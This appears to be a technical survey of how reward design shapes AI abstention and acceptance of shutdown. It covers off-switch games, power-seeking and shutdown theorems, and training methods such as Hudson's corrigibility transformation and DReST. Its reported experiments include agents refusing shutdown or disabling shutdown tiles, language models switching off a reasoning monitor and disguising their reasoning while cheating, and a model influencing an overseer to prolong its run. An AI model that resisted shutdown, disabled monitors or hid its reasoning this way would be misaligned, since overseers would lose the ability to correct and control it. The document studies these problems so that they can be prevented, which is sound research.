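The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its probability of being right, p. The expected reward is then p², so a model that is right 60% of the time earns 0.36 on average by stating a confidence of 0.6, but only 0.2 by claiming certainty. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best to give its most probable answer.

A logarithmic penalty also rewards honest confidence when used alone, but combined with a point for a right answer it can favour deliberate errors. If a model's best answer has a 0.2 chance of being right, giving it with a stated confidence of 0.2 earns about −0.3 points on average, while giving an answer the model is sure is wrong, with a stated confidence of 0, earns 0. With the squared penalty, the honest best answer earns 0.04 on average and the deliberate error still earns 0.

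*Calibration*, which means matching stated confidence to average accuracy, is not enough to make abstention useful. A model that is right on 40% of questions and always states 0.4 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone decide which answers to trust. The reward is higher when the model can tell the questions apart. By always stating 0.4, it scores an average of 0.16 points per question. If it could recognise that its chance of being right was 0.8 on half of the questions and zero on the rest, it would average 0.32.

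### What the caution costs

Changing the threshold for answering reduces one kind of error but increases another. When Nguyen and colleagues strengthened the abstaining components, the model answered fewer unanswerable questions, but its rate of needless abstention on answerable ones rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. To reduce both errors, a model has to get better at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

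One measure of selectivity is how many wrong answers a model avoids for each right answer it gives up. The table below shows this ratio, calculated from the results of Jha and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, alongside the ratio for abstaining at random.

| Model and test | Right answers lost (points) | Wrong answers avoided (points) | Avoided per right answer lost | If abstaining at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
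| Qwen3-4B, medical exams, r = 0.3 | 17.4 | 17.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA, binary reward | about 4.7 | 21.7 | about 5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, PopQA, binary reward | about 2.4 | 44.4 | about 18 | 3.5 |

In all three cases, the model avoided more wrong answers for each right answer lost than it would have by abstaining at random. On the medical exams, though, it lost about one right answer for each wrong answer it avoided. The rows can't be used to compare the rewards, because the models and questions differ. They also don't prove that training made the models better at telling questions they would get right from ones they would get wrong. The original models may already have had that ability without using it, and neither study compared its trained model with the original model set to abstain below a confidence threshold.

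*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tests three models that their developers had fine-tuned to abstain, using the same questions about the video game *Minecraft*. The model receives five passages from the March 2025 version of a fan-written encyclopedia. That version contains the answers to 700 of the questions. The other 300 are about features that the encyclopedia documented later, such as copper horse armour. For these, a response counts as correct only if it states that the model lacks the information. A response that copper horse armour doesn't exist counts as a failure.

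Fine-tuning raised the rate of correct abstention in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the resulting model, Trust-Align 3B, attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. All three fine-tuned models matched or came close to the best combinations of attempting and abstaining that other models had reached. Thakur and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moved the models along the trade-off between attempting and abstaining, not beyond it. But those best combinations come from other models, some much larger, so fine-tuning might still have improved on what the starting models could achieve.

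Better information did help models decide when to answer and when to abstain. Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models, some with step-by-step reasoning both on and off, for a total of 40 configurations. When given the five passages, 33 of the 40 attempted more of the answerable questions and correctly abstained on more of the unanswerable ones than they had without any passages. But letting the models request further passages lowered the average rate of correct abstention from 56.4% to 46.4%, while answer accuracy rose by less than one point.

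Using a model's internal signals can improve the trade-off without new information. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the activity of the components they had identified and used it to determine when the model should abstain. Needless abstention fell from 32.0% to 12.7%, and the share of correct decisions rose from 69% to 81%. An older type of detector that draws on the model's activations more broadly reached 79%, so these particular components add only a modest advantage. On two question sets the classifier had not been trained on, its share of correct decisions was still about 7 percentage points higher than that of the models by themselves.

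*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* achieved a similar gain by monitoring the model's activations as it reasoned and encouraging it to abstain when they indicated an unsolvable problem. Abstention on unsolvable competition problems rose from 16.9% to 60.9% in the weakest model and from 54.2% to 78.2% in the strongest. None of the five models lost more than 2.5 points of accuracy on solvable problems. Both methods depend on labelled examples of answerable and unanswerable questions, and neither study tested whether its method catches wrong answers to answerable questions.

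## When accepting shutdown earns the most reward

A language model earns more reward by abstaining when wrong answers are penalised enough and it can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong. With shutdown, the operator may be the one who can tell when the agent is likely to go wrong. An agent that accepts shutdown loses the reward for the unfinished task, so accepting earns more only if the operator mostly intervenes when continuing would have earned less than stopping.

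### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study this choice with a robot that is considering a single action. The action has a payoff U for a human. The human knows U but can't write it down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's goal is to make the human's payoff as high as possible, and it moves first:

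1. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, for a payoff of U.
2. It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
3. It can announce the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, for a payoff of U, or switches it off, for a payoff of 0.

A human who never makes mistakes allows the action exactly when U is positive, so waiting always yields the larger of U and 0. A robot that doesn't wait must make the same choice whatever the value of U.

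Let A be the average gain from the good cases, which is the probability of a positive payoff times its average size, and let B be the average loss from the bad cases. Acting earns A − B, switching off earns 0, and waiting earns A. Waiting therefore beats acting by B and beats switching off by A, and its advantage over the better of the two is

Δ = min(A, B).

The advantage of waiting is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could have a positive or a negative payoff. Suppose the payoff is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Then A = 0.6 × 10 = 6 and B = 0.4 × 20 = 8, so on average acting earns A − B = −2, switching off earns 0 and waiting earns A = 6.

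The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that the payoff is +10, acting earns 9.7 and waiting earns 9.9. Waiting then adds only 0.2 points, so the robot would act immediately if the penalty for using the human's time were larger than that.

Waiting helps because the human's decision carries information about U. If the switch instead tripped at random half the time, waiting would earn −1 in the first example and 4.85 in the second, and the robot would do better to decide for itself. The robot accepts shutdown because the human is probably right, which is a narrower basis than the standing acceptance of correction that Soares and colleagues want.

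### Operators who make mistakes

Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whatever the payoff. In the first example, waiting earns

6(1 − e) − 8e = 6 − 14e,

which is better than switching off as long as e is below 6/14, or about 0.43. For the robot that is 99% sure, waiting earns 9.9 − 10.1e. This beats acting, at 9.7, only if e is below about 0.02. In general, waiting pays when

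e < min(A, B)/(A + B).

| Probability that the payoff is +10 | Acting | Waiting, if the human never errs | Highest error rate at which waiting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

In the last row, the robot is certain about what the human wants. Waiting is then as good as acting if the human never makes mistakes, and worse if there is any chance of error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers several models of human error and also concludes that an AI system will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

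Stopping a good action and allowing a bad one matter to different degrees. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives each mistake its own error rate. The value of waiting becomes A(1 − e₊) − B·e₋, where e₊ is the chance of stopping a good action and e₋ the chance of allowing a bad one. (The paper's main theorem has a misprint here, but the proof gives this formula.) The robot that is 99% sure does better to act than to wait for an operator who stops 3% of good actions, but waiting is better if the operator never stops a good action, even if they miss most of the bad ones.

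Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it should do and the passenger's judgement is poor, so offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. They also consider a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

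Δ = σ² · (average slope of h) − |μ| · (probability of being overruled),

where h(U) is the probability that the human allows an action with payoff U. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's decisions follow the payoff. The second is what being overruled would cost if it happened at random.

A designer might therefore want to make the robot less certain than its evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the added uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but lowered the human's payoff, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

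Learning also reduces deference. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and infers the human's preferences from the orders so far. The paper proves that the best such robot obeys every order only if the human always gives the best one. If the human makes mistakes, a robot that learns the true preferences eventually follows only the orders that are in fact best. More frequent human errors slow its learning but increase what it eventually gains by disobeying.

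That result assumes the robot has the right model of what people care about. When Milli and colleagues left out some of the features that mattered to the human, the simulated robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that obeyed blindly. When they added irrelevant features instead, the robot became more obedient and still did better than a blindly obedient one. They suggest that the robot obey a fixed number of orders first, check whether its model can account for them, and keep obeying if it can't. The researchers studied orders in general and did not test shutdown separately.

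### Errors in the robot's beliefs

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* shows how a programming error can remove a system's incentive to defer to humans. In its simplest game, a system chooses between a safe course worth 1 point and a risky one worth either 2 points or −50, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. One system in ten has a sign error in its reward function and values the bad outcome at +54. A faulty system takes the risky course whatever the human orders. It also ignores a later shutdown command, because it expects either 2 or 54 points from continuing.

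The bad outcome occurs with a faulty system in 5% of games, which lowers the average score by 2.5 points per game. The human can score at most 2 points in a game, so they lose points on average whatever orders they give. If programmers build in a shutdown command that the system can't refuse, the human can order the safe course, shut down any system that disobeys, and score 0.9 points on average. But the faulty system avoids the point where the command applies if there is a route around it.

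The faulty system is uncertain about which outcome will occur but not about the sign of its reward, so the human's command can't correct the error. The check that Milli and colleagues propose can also miss such faults. A system that can't tell two actions apart may count every order as correctly predicted, even if one of those actions is shutting down.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that an agent might also not defer because it may not value learning or may not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. The off-switch result parallels a theorem that free information never lowers expected utility, but an agent that doesn't decide by expected utility need not seek such information. Uncertainty about whether the agent will learn people's actual preferences, like human error in the calculations above, weakens the link between the human's decision and the payoff.

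The robot may also have better sources of information than the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it could then have reason to disable the off switch, learn what it needs from those sources and decide for itself.

### When the human knows less than the robot

In the basic game, the human has all the relevant knowledge. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) splits that knowledge between the two players. In its example, an assistant has obtained code for deleting files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code earns 0.

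| Payoff from running the code | Old-style code | New-style code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human has to decide without knowing the type of code. The human then does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, which earns (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The pair do better if the assistant runs old-style code without asking and waits only when the code is new-style. That earns (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, and Garber and colleagues find that no other arrangement does as well. The assistant bypasses the human half the time, even though both want the same thing and the human makes no reasoning errors.

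If the assistant could tell the human which type of code it had, the human could make every decision correctly and the average payoff would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that when one player knows everything the other knows, or the other can report all it has seen, the better-informed player can safely make every decision. Partial remedies are less reliable. Garber and colleagues construct cases where the assistant defers less often after the human gets more information, the assistant gets less, or the two can exchange a limited message. The average payoff never falls when the players gain information or can communicate more, so a designer who looked only at the payoff would not notice that the assistant was deferring less.

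### From the game to a training run

The off-switch game is a small *assistance game*, in which a human and an AI system share a payoff but the system is uncertain about the human's preferences. Garber and colleagues cite an argument that assistance games are a better basis for training than RLHF, because a single policy both learns what people want and acts on it, so it can ask questions when the answers would help.

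Training does not require an ordinary reinforcement learner to doubt that its reward measures what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an agent without this doubt has an incentive to disable its off switch unless the human is perfectly rational.

Reward-maximising training could still produce deference if designers built the off-switch game into the episodes. Suppose each episode has a 60% chance of a +10 payoff and a 40% chance of −20. The agent can't see which it faces, but a simulated operator can, and switches it off in the bad cases. If the reward equals the payoff, waiting earns 6 on average and acting earns −2, so training strengthens waiting. The network doesn't have to represent any doubt about its reward function, because the uncertainty comes from the variety of episodes, as it does in memory-based meta-learning. *The Oversight Game* (2025) generalises the off-switch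 game in a similar way. Its AI chooses between acting alone and asking for oversight, and the incentive to ask comes from the rewards it learns about, without built-in uncertainty about the human's true reward function.

The result depends on the reward penalising harm. Suppose the episodes and the operator stay the same, but any completed action earns 10 points, harmful or not. Acting now then earns 10 and waiting earns 6, so training removes the habit of waiting. A designer who didn't foresee some kind of harm would create this situation by accidentally leaving that harm out of the reward, and would later want the off switch to work in those cases.

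### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Some theorists argue that agents will avoid shutdown under most reward functions. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved the best-known result of this kind in 2021. Thorstad restates and criticises their argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

Suppose a robot can end up in room A, in room B, or switched off, and the reward depends only on which of these happens. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these three endings. Being switched off gets the highest reward in two of them, so the best policy avoids shutdown in the other four. With nine rooms instead of two, being switched off gets the highest reward in one assignment in ten.

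Turner and colleagues generalise this to agents that move through many states. They define the *power* of a state s as

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward in s itself, V(s) is the highest discounted return available from s, and the average is over the reward functions the agent might have. The factor in front keeps the number finite as the discount factor γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is the ability to do well later under a range of possible goals. The argument about shutdown runs as follows:

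1. The agent follows a policy that is optimal for some reward function over states.
2. Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave, while staying on gives access to a larger set of possible futures. After relabelling some states, that set includes a copy of the single future that shutdown offers.
3. It follows mathematically that, however the rewards are first assigned, at least as many ways of reshuffling them among the states favour staying on as favour shutdown.
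4. Agents that people actually build are about as likely to have one reshuffled reward function as another.
5. Such agents will therefore tend to avoid shutdown.

Turner and colleagues also conjecture that optimal agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Thorstad adds step 4, which is not part of the theorem, as the most natural way to get from a count of reward functions to a prediction about agents, and then argues that it is implausible. A person who would help an old lady across the street could not easily have ended up with values that would lead them to rob her, even if there are many kinds of robbery. The model doesn't describe how agents acquire their values, so it can't show which values are likely.

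Thorstad also tests the counting argument with an example called Dreamland. Designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland has 20 possible endings and the rooms have two, a random assignment of different rewards puts the best ending in Dreamland 20 times in 22. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to enter. It seems more likely that the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do than that this is an easy solution to the problem. A trained agent would probably value all the sheep-counting states about equally, which random assignments do not reflect.

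The criticism doesn't refute the theorem, but it makes the theorem much less useful for prediction. It is less reassuring about agents trained on ordinary task rewards, because designers don't choose those at random. The delivery robot described earlier loses points when someone switches it off, and we can see this without any counting. A different task reward can have the opposite effect. If the robot loses a point for every minute until it finishes, and shutdown stops the losses, the best policy for a long job may be to get itself switched off.

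Thorstad's other main objection concerns the content of goals. An agent can seek power in Turner's sense in order to benefit humanity or save the whales, and agents with several goals may refuse to sacrifice one for another. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to infect people with tumours to speed up the research. This is weak evidence about how an agent trained for reward would act, because the question drew attention to the harm, and Okumura's models were also much more careful when the prompt pointed out the problem.

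### Thornley's shutdown theorem

Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, takes a different approach and asks what follows from an agent's having preferences of a familiar kind. The agent is in a situation where it can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. Thorstad sets out the six premises in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*:

1. The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
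2. Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes X at least as much as Y and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
3. It prefers a higher chance of an outcome it likes better.
4. It is indifferent between gambles that differ only in how they divide probability between outcomes it likes equally.
5. It plans by predicting what it would choose at the next step after each action open to it now.
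6. It does not care in itself whether it has interfered with the button, only about what follows.

Thornley proves that if such an agent prefers what it expects with the button unpressed to what it expects with it pressed, it will reliably try to prevent the press. If it has the opposite preference, it will try to cause the press. Suppose the chance of a press is 0.5 if the agent does nothing, 0.1 if it tries to prevent one and 0.9 if it tries to cause one. If the agent gets 10 points for carrying on and 0 for being shut down, trying to prevent the press raises its average score from 5 to 9. If it gets 12 points for being shut down instead, trying to cause the press raises the average from 11 to 11.8. Further theorems in the same paper suggest that agents will often try to prevent or cause a press even when they have to give up something to do so.

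Thorstad accepts the first five premises for the sake of argument but distinguishes conditional from unconditional preferences. A dog that has picked up something disgusting would rather eat it than not, but may prefer to drop it once its owner asks. The theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. A request could change the outcome because it is evidence that something is wrong, as in the off-switch game, or because an agent that respects people's wishes may object to defying it. Such an objection would contradict the sixth premise.

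The first of these replies depends on how the agent values the harm. Suppose a plan is worth 10 points if it goes well and has a 0.1% chance of ending in disaster. Operators ask for a shutdown before 90% of disasters and in 5% of other cases. After a request, the chance of disaster rises to about 1.8%. If the agent values a disaster at −1,000 points, carrying on is worth about −8, and it should stop. If it values a disaster at −100, carrying on is still worth about 8, and it should prevent the shutdown. An agent that valued disasters positively because of a sign error would raise its estimate of the plan's value after a request.

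Thornley argues that it would be hard to train an agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button. Thorstad responds that designers would need such training only if the agent were already disposed to cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop, and the theorem does not show that it is. It is fair to ask for further premises from arguments about existential risk, which are Thorstad's main target. But an agent could resist a routine shutdown in the middle of a task without being indifferent to catastrophe. An ordinary task reward contains no term for tampering with the button, so the reward itself fits the sixth premise. Any aversion to tampering has to come from the starting model or from something designers add to the training objective.

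### Favoured, penalised or tied

A single formula covers these cases for an agent that maximises its training reward. Compare a policy that accepts shutdown with one that always blocks it and otherwise behaves identically. The two earn different rewards only when the operator tries to press the switch, apart from any cost of blocking. Let P be the probability of an attempted press, V the average reward for carrying on in exactly those cases, S the reward for being shut down, and c the cost of blocking, including any penalty. Then

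average reward for accepting − average reward for blocking = P(S − V) + c.

| What the agent meets in training | P | V | S | c | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator stops harmful actions, and the reward counts the harm | 0.4 | −20 | 0 | 0 | +8 |
| Same presses, but any completed action earns 10 | 0.4 | 10 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Same again, with a 5-point penalty for blocking | 0.4 | 10 | 0 | 5 | +1 |
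| 99% of actions are good, and the operator errs 10% of the time | 0.108 | 7.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.81 |
| Shutdown earns as much as carrying on | 0.4 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody presses the switch, and blocking costs nothing | 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training favours accepting shutdown when doing so earns more reward than refusing, and penalises it when it earns less. If the rewards are equal, training favours neither choice.

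The formula applies separately to each kind of situation the agent can recognise. Suppose half the training episodes match the first row and half match the second. Always accepting shutdown earns 6 points on average and always blocking it earns 4, so an agent that can't tell the two kinds apart earns the most by accepting. An agent that can tell them apart earns 8 on average by accepting shutdown where the reward counts the harm and blocking it where the reward does not.

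## Training objectives built to remove the reason to resist shutdown

Designers can't foresee every harm and subtract it from the reward, so some researchers have looked for ways to remove the loss an agent incurs when it is shut down, whatever its task. The size of that loss depends partly on the learning rule, because agents trained with different rules can learn different things from the same rewards.

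### Interruptions during training

Suppose a delivery robot can reach its depot through a hall, for 10 points, or around the building, for 8. In the hall an operator takes the controls half the time and makes the robot turn back, which earns nothing. Two common methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both learn Q-values. After each step they move the estimate for the action taken towards a target, where r is the reward just received and s′ is the next situation:

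Q-learning: r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that actually came next.

Under either rule the robot learns that going forward in the hall earns 10 points and turning back earns 0. Q-learning values entering the hall at 10, the better of the two (ignoring discounting). Sarsa averages over what happened there, including the operator's choices, and values it at 5. The Q-learning robot therefore walks into the hall, while the Sarsa robot goes around and never meets the operator. If the robot could lock the operator out for 1 point, the Sarsa robot would do so, since it would then earn 9 points instead of the 8 it gets by going around. The Q-learning robot would gain nothing from the lock.

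Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong built on this difference in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They also proposed a modified Sarsa. Its target uses the action the robot's own policy would have picked instead of the operator's, so entering the hall is again worth 10. In 2021, Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt analysed the wider problem of modified actions, where something replaces the action an agent chose. They found that some algorithms ignore the replacements, while others learn to avoid those that lower the reward.

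The protection is fragile because it requires the training record to show that the robot turned back. If the record shows "forward" followed by a failed delivery, the forward action itself averages 5 points, and Q-learning avoids the hall too. The same happens if the operator cuts the power and the episode ends there. The simplest policy-gradient methods update on the returns that followed each choice, so they assign the hall 5 points and learn to go around it.

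Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, adds that Orseau and Armstrong's approach works only if the description of the environment leaves out the agent and its shutdown signals. If so, the approach does not work for an agent that can reason about its own off switch.

### Paying each action as if the agent had refused

Hudson changes the reward and leaves the learning rule free. The method applies to goal updates in general, and treats shutdown as one kind of update. It has four steps:

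1. Add a yes-or-no choice to every action, so that the agent either accepts or refuses any update that arrives through the developer's official channel while it acts. Refusing costs nothing.
2. For each action, predict the return under the original goal if the agent took that action, refused updates and went on pursuing the goal.
3. Pay the agent this predicted value as soon as it chooses, whether it chose to accept or refuse, and add a small bonus δ if it chose to accept.
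4. Set the discount factor to 0, so that the agent cares only about this immediate payment.

Writing a₀ for an action combined with refusal and a₁ for the same action combined with acceptance, the new reward is

R(s, aᵢ) = Q(s, a₀) + δ · [1 if i = 1, otherwise 0].

Take a robot whose direct route crosses a tile that triggers a shutdown request 90% of the time. Reaching the target is worth 10 points. A detour to a button that disables the tile costs 1 point. The values before and after the change, with δ = 1, are:

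| Choice | Original goal | Transformed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept | 1 | 11 |
| Detour to the button, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Detour to the button, accept | 9 | 10 |

Under the original goal, the robot goes straight ahead and refuses to stop. If its designers made refusal impossible, its best option would be the detour, which earns 9 points rather than 1. Letting the robot refuse without losing points makes the detour pointless, and the new reward is then higher for accepting shutdown than for refusing it.

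If nobody presses the off switch in training, ordinary rewards are the same whether a policy would accept or resist shutdown. The bonus also breaks this tie, because accepting earns δ more at every step, even without a shutdown request.

Hudson proves that, before any update, an agent that maximises the new reward does as well on the original task as one with the original goal. No other goal that is corrigible by Hudson's definition does better. The proof assumes that the original goal places no value on its own survival and that the environment responds only to the agent's actions, not to its goal. Because the agent receives the reward before its action takes effect, it also can't increase that reward by tampering with its goal or the predictor.

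Several gaps remain. The agent has no reason to avoid blocking updates when doing so loses it no reward, so Hudson recommends making it lose at least a little reward for disrupting the update equipment. The agent may also break the equipment by accident while pursuing something else. The reward also gives it no reason to repair a broken switch, the same gap that *Human Control* found in utility indifference.

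#### Gridworld tests

In Hudson's first test, an agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal worth 32 points and must pass two tiles that each shut it down 90% of the time. One tile carries the developer's official signal. The other stands for shutdown from any other source. Each has a button that disables it. The intended behaviour is to disable only the second tile and accept shutdown from the first. Hudson trained 64 agents with each method. With both tiles active, the results were:

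| Training method | Reached the goal (%) | Disabled the official tile (%) | Refused shutdown (%) | Accepted shutdown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 87.5 | 10.9 | 78.1 | 6.3 |
| Large extra reward for shutdown | 85.9 | 10.9 | 75.0 | 9.4 |
| Refusal impossible | 48.4 | 62.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Transformed reward | 10.9 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 89.1 |

The official tile sends a request only 90% of the time, so the agents with the transformed reward accepted nearly every request. All of them reached the goal when the official tile was off. As the theory predicts, the agents that could not refuse mostly disabled the tile before they got there.

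The second row is harder to explain by incentives. Those agents earned 128 points for accepting shutdown, four times the value of the goal, and still refused three times in four. All the agents had first practised on example runs in which the agent refused shutdown, and 1,024 further episodes were apparently too few to undo the habit. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about what a large reward for shutdown would teach in a longer run. In theory, such a reward would teach the agent to step back onto the tile until a request came, but Hudson did not observe this.

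The second test asks whether an agent will let developers change its goal. The agent earns a point for every fruit it picks. If it picks an unripe fruit under supervision, it usually receives an update that would make it pick only ripe fruit. In grids with plenty of fruit, agents with the ordinary reward accepted an update in 5% of test runs, and those with the transformed reward did so in 98%. Agents that could not refuse learned to avoid supervised fruit, picking 0.33 per run compared with 7.8 for the ordinary agents. A large reward for accepting updates was almost as effective as the transformed reward in these grids (96%), but less effective when fruit was scarce (74% against 95%).

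#### A test by prompt

Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, without training them. Hudson gave each model 64 programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass, told it to cheat, and warned that a monitor would read its reasoning and stop the code from running if it detected the cheating. When told that they could switch the monitor off, the models did so on 73% of tasks on average. A prompt describing the transformed goal cut this to 1%. It also cut attempts to disguise the reasoning from 17% to 0.1%, but the models cheated about as often as before.

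This is weak evidence for the training method. The new prompt instructed the models to behave as though they would disable the monitor, but not to actually disable it, so a model that merely follows instructions would produce the same result. Hudson expects training with the transformed reward to work more robustly, but has so far tried it only in the gridworlds, where a second output of the network supplied the predicted values. The method depends on these predictions, which could be wrong in a large model.

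### Rewarding an agent for varying how long it runs

Another proposal leaves the agent free to influence its shutdown but tries to make it unwilling to give anything up to do so. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tests a reward designed for this purpose, called DReST (*discounted reward for same-length trajectories*).

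In their example, an agent has two moves before shutdown, which is enough to collect a coin worth 2. Pressing a button delays shutdown by one move and brings a coin worth 4 within reach. An ordinary reward makes the agent press the button every time. DReST works as follows:

1. The agent plays the same grid many times in a row. Cullen and colleagues used 32 runs.
2. It can't observe or remember which run lengths it chose before.
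3. In each run, the training program divides the value of the coins collected by the most that a run of that length could collect. The 2-point coin on a short run and the 4-point coin on a long run therefore both count as 1.
4. It multiplies the result by a factor that shrinks if the agent has chosen this length often and grows if it has chosen it rarely.

For a coin of value c, the reward in run i is

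r = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m,

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the best possible total for this length. The term (i − 1)/k is how often the agent would have chosen each length so far if it had divided its choices equally. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, a series might begin like this:

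| Run | Choice | Earlier runs of this length, a | Exponent | Factor | c/m | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Long, 4-point coin | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Long, 4-point coin | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 3 | Short, 2-point coin | 0 | −1 | 1.11 | 1 | 1.11 |
| 4 | Long, 2-point coin | 2 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.47 |

Over 32 runs, an agent that chooses the same length for every run and takes the best coin available at that length earns about 15.9 points. An agent that instead chooses between the two lengths at random, with equal probability, averages about 32.7. Strict alternation would earn slightly more, at 32.9, so the agent must not remember its earlier choices. Without memory, it can vary the length only by choosing at random.

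The earlier result that some optimal policy never randomises doesn't apply here, because the reward depends on past runs that the agent can't see. An earlier paper on DReST proved that any policy with the highest expected reward over a series picks each length equally often and collects as much as possible given the length. Two measures capture these properties. *Neutrality* is the entropy of the run lengths,

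Neutrality = −Σ P(l) · log₂ P(l),

where P(l) is the probability of length l. With two lengths it is 1 for an even split, 0.47 for 90 to 10, and 0 if the agent always picks the same one. *Usefulness* is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose:

Usefulness = Σ P(l) · (average coins collected at length l)/(most coins available at length l).

#### From random choice to leaving shutdown alone

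An agent that chooses at random between two run lengths may still give up something to get the longer one. If it is merely indifferent between them, it will switch to the long run as soon as someone adds a coin to that run. DReST trains the agent to keep randomising whether the long run offers 4 points or 5, because c/m is 1 in both cases. Economists call such preferences *incomplete*. Thornley's shutdown theorem does not cover them, because it assumes that the agent either prefers one of any two outcomes or is indifferent between them.

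Thornley argues that a competent agent with these preferences will behave sensibly in a world of chance. Given two options that leave the same run lengths possible, it picks X over Y if

Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l),

where u(X | l) is the expected value of X given that the run has length l. The probabilities of the lengths do not appear, so the agent gains nothing by shifting them.

Suppose a system has an even chance of a short run, worth 10 points, and a long one, worth 30. It can raise the chance of a long run to 90% by giving up 2 points, whichever run it gets. An agent that maximises its average score would do this, because the average rises from 20 to 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 28 = 26. Thornley's agent maximises the unweighted sum of the scores for the two lengths, which would fall from 40 to 36, so it would keep the 2 points.

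Hudson objects that this rule doesn't account for how likely each length is. Suppose an operator has ordered a shutdown that will almost certainly succeed. One option yields 10 points if the shutdown succeeds and 0 if it fails, while another yields 8 and 5. The sums are 10 and 13, so the agent picks the second option, giving up 2 points in the likely case to gain 5 in a very unlikely one. Designers can give some lengths less weight by rescaling u, but the weights don't adjust when the order arrives.

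### What DReST taught small agents and language models

Cullen and colleagues first trained agents in grids of up to five by five cells, with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C. Each agent trained for 100 million steps on 976 grids. The researchers then tested it on 200 grids based on designs that it had never seen, even rotated or reflected. The averages over five training runs were:

| Algorithm and reward | Usefulness on new grids | Neutrality on new grids |
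|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

An agent that split its choices about 79 to 21 in every grid would score a Neutrality of 0.75. The higher Usefulness surprised the researchers, especially since the ordinary agents did better on the training grids. They suggest that the random choices reduced overfitting. The definition of Usefulness may also contribute, because each agent is scored only on the lengths it picks, and an agent that always takes the long run may face the harder half of the task.

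Playing each grid 32 times did not slow learning here. The DReST agents overtook the ordinary ones on new grids within 10 million steps.

#### Language models

The April 2026 version of the study also fine-tuned two copies of Llama-3.2-3B on 400 multiple-choice prompts that described such grids, one with an ordinary reward and the other with the DReST reward. On 1,000 new prompts with larger coin values, both had a Usefulness of 1. Neutrality was 0 with the ordinary reward and 0.97 with DReST. The researchers then offered each model a way to influence a human overseer and so make a longer run more likely. The ordinary copy took it on 91 of 100 prompts and the DReST copy on 47. Each prompt had two options, so a model that had only learned to answer at random would take it about as often as the DReST copy did.

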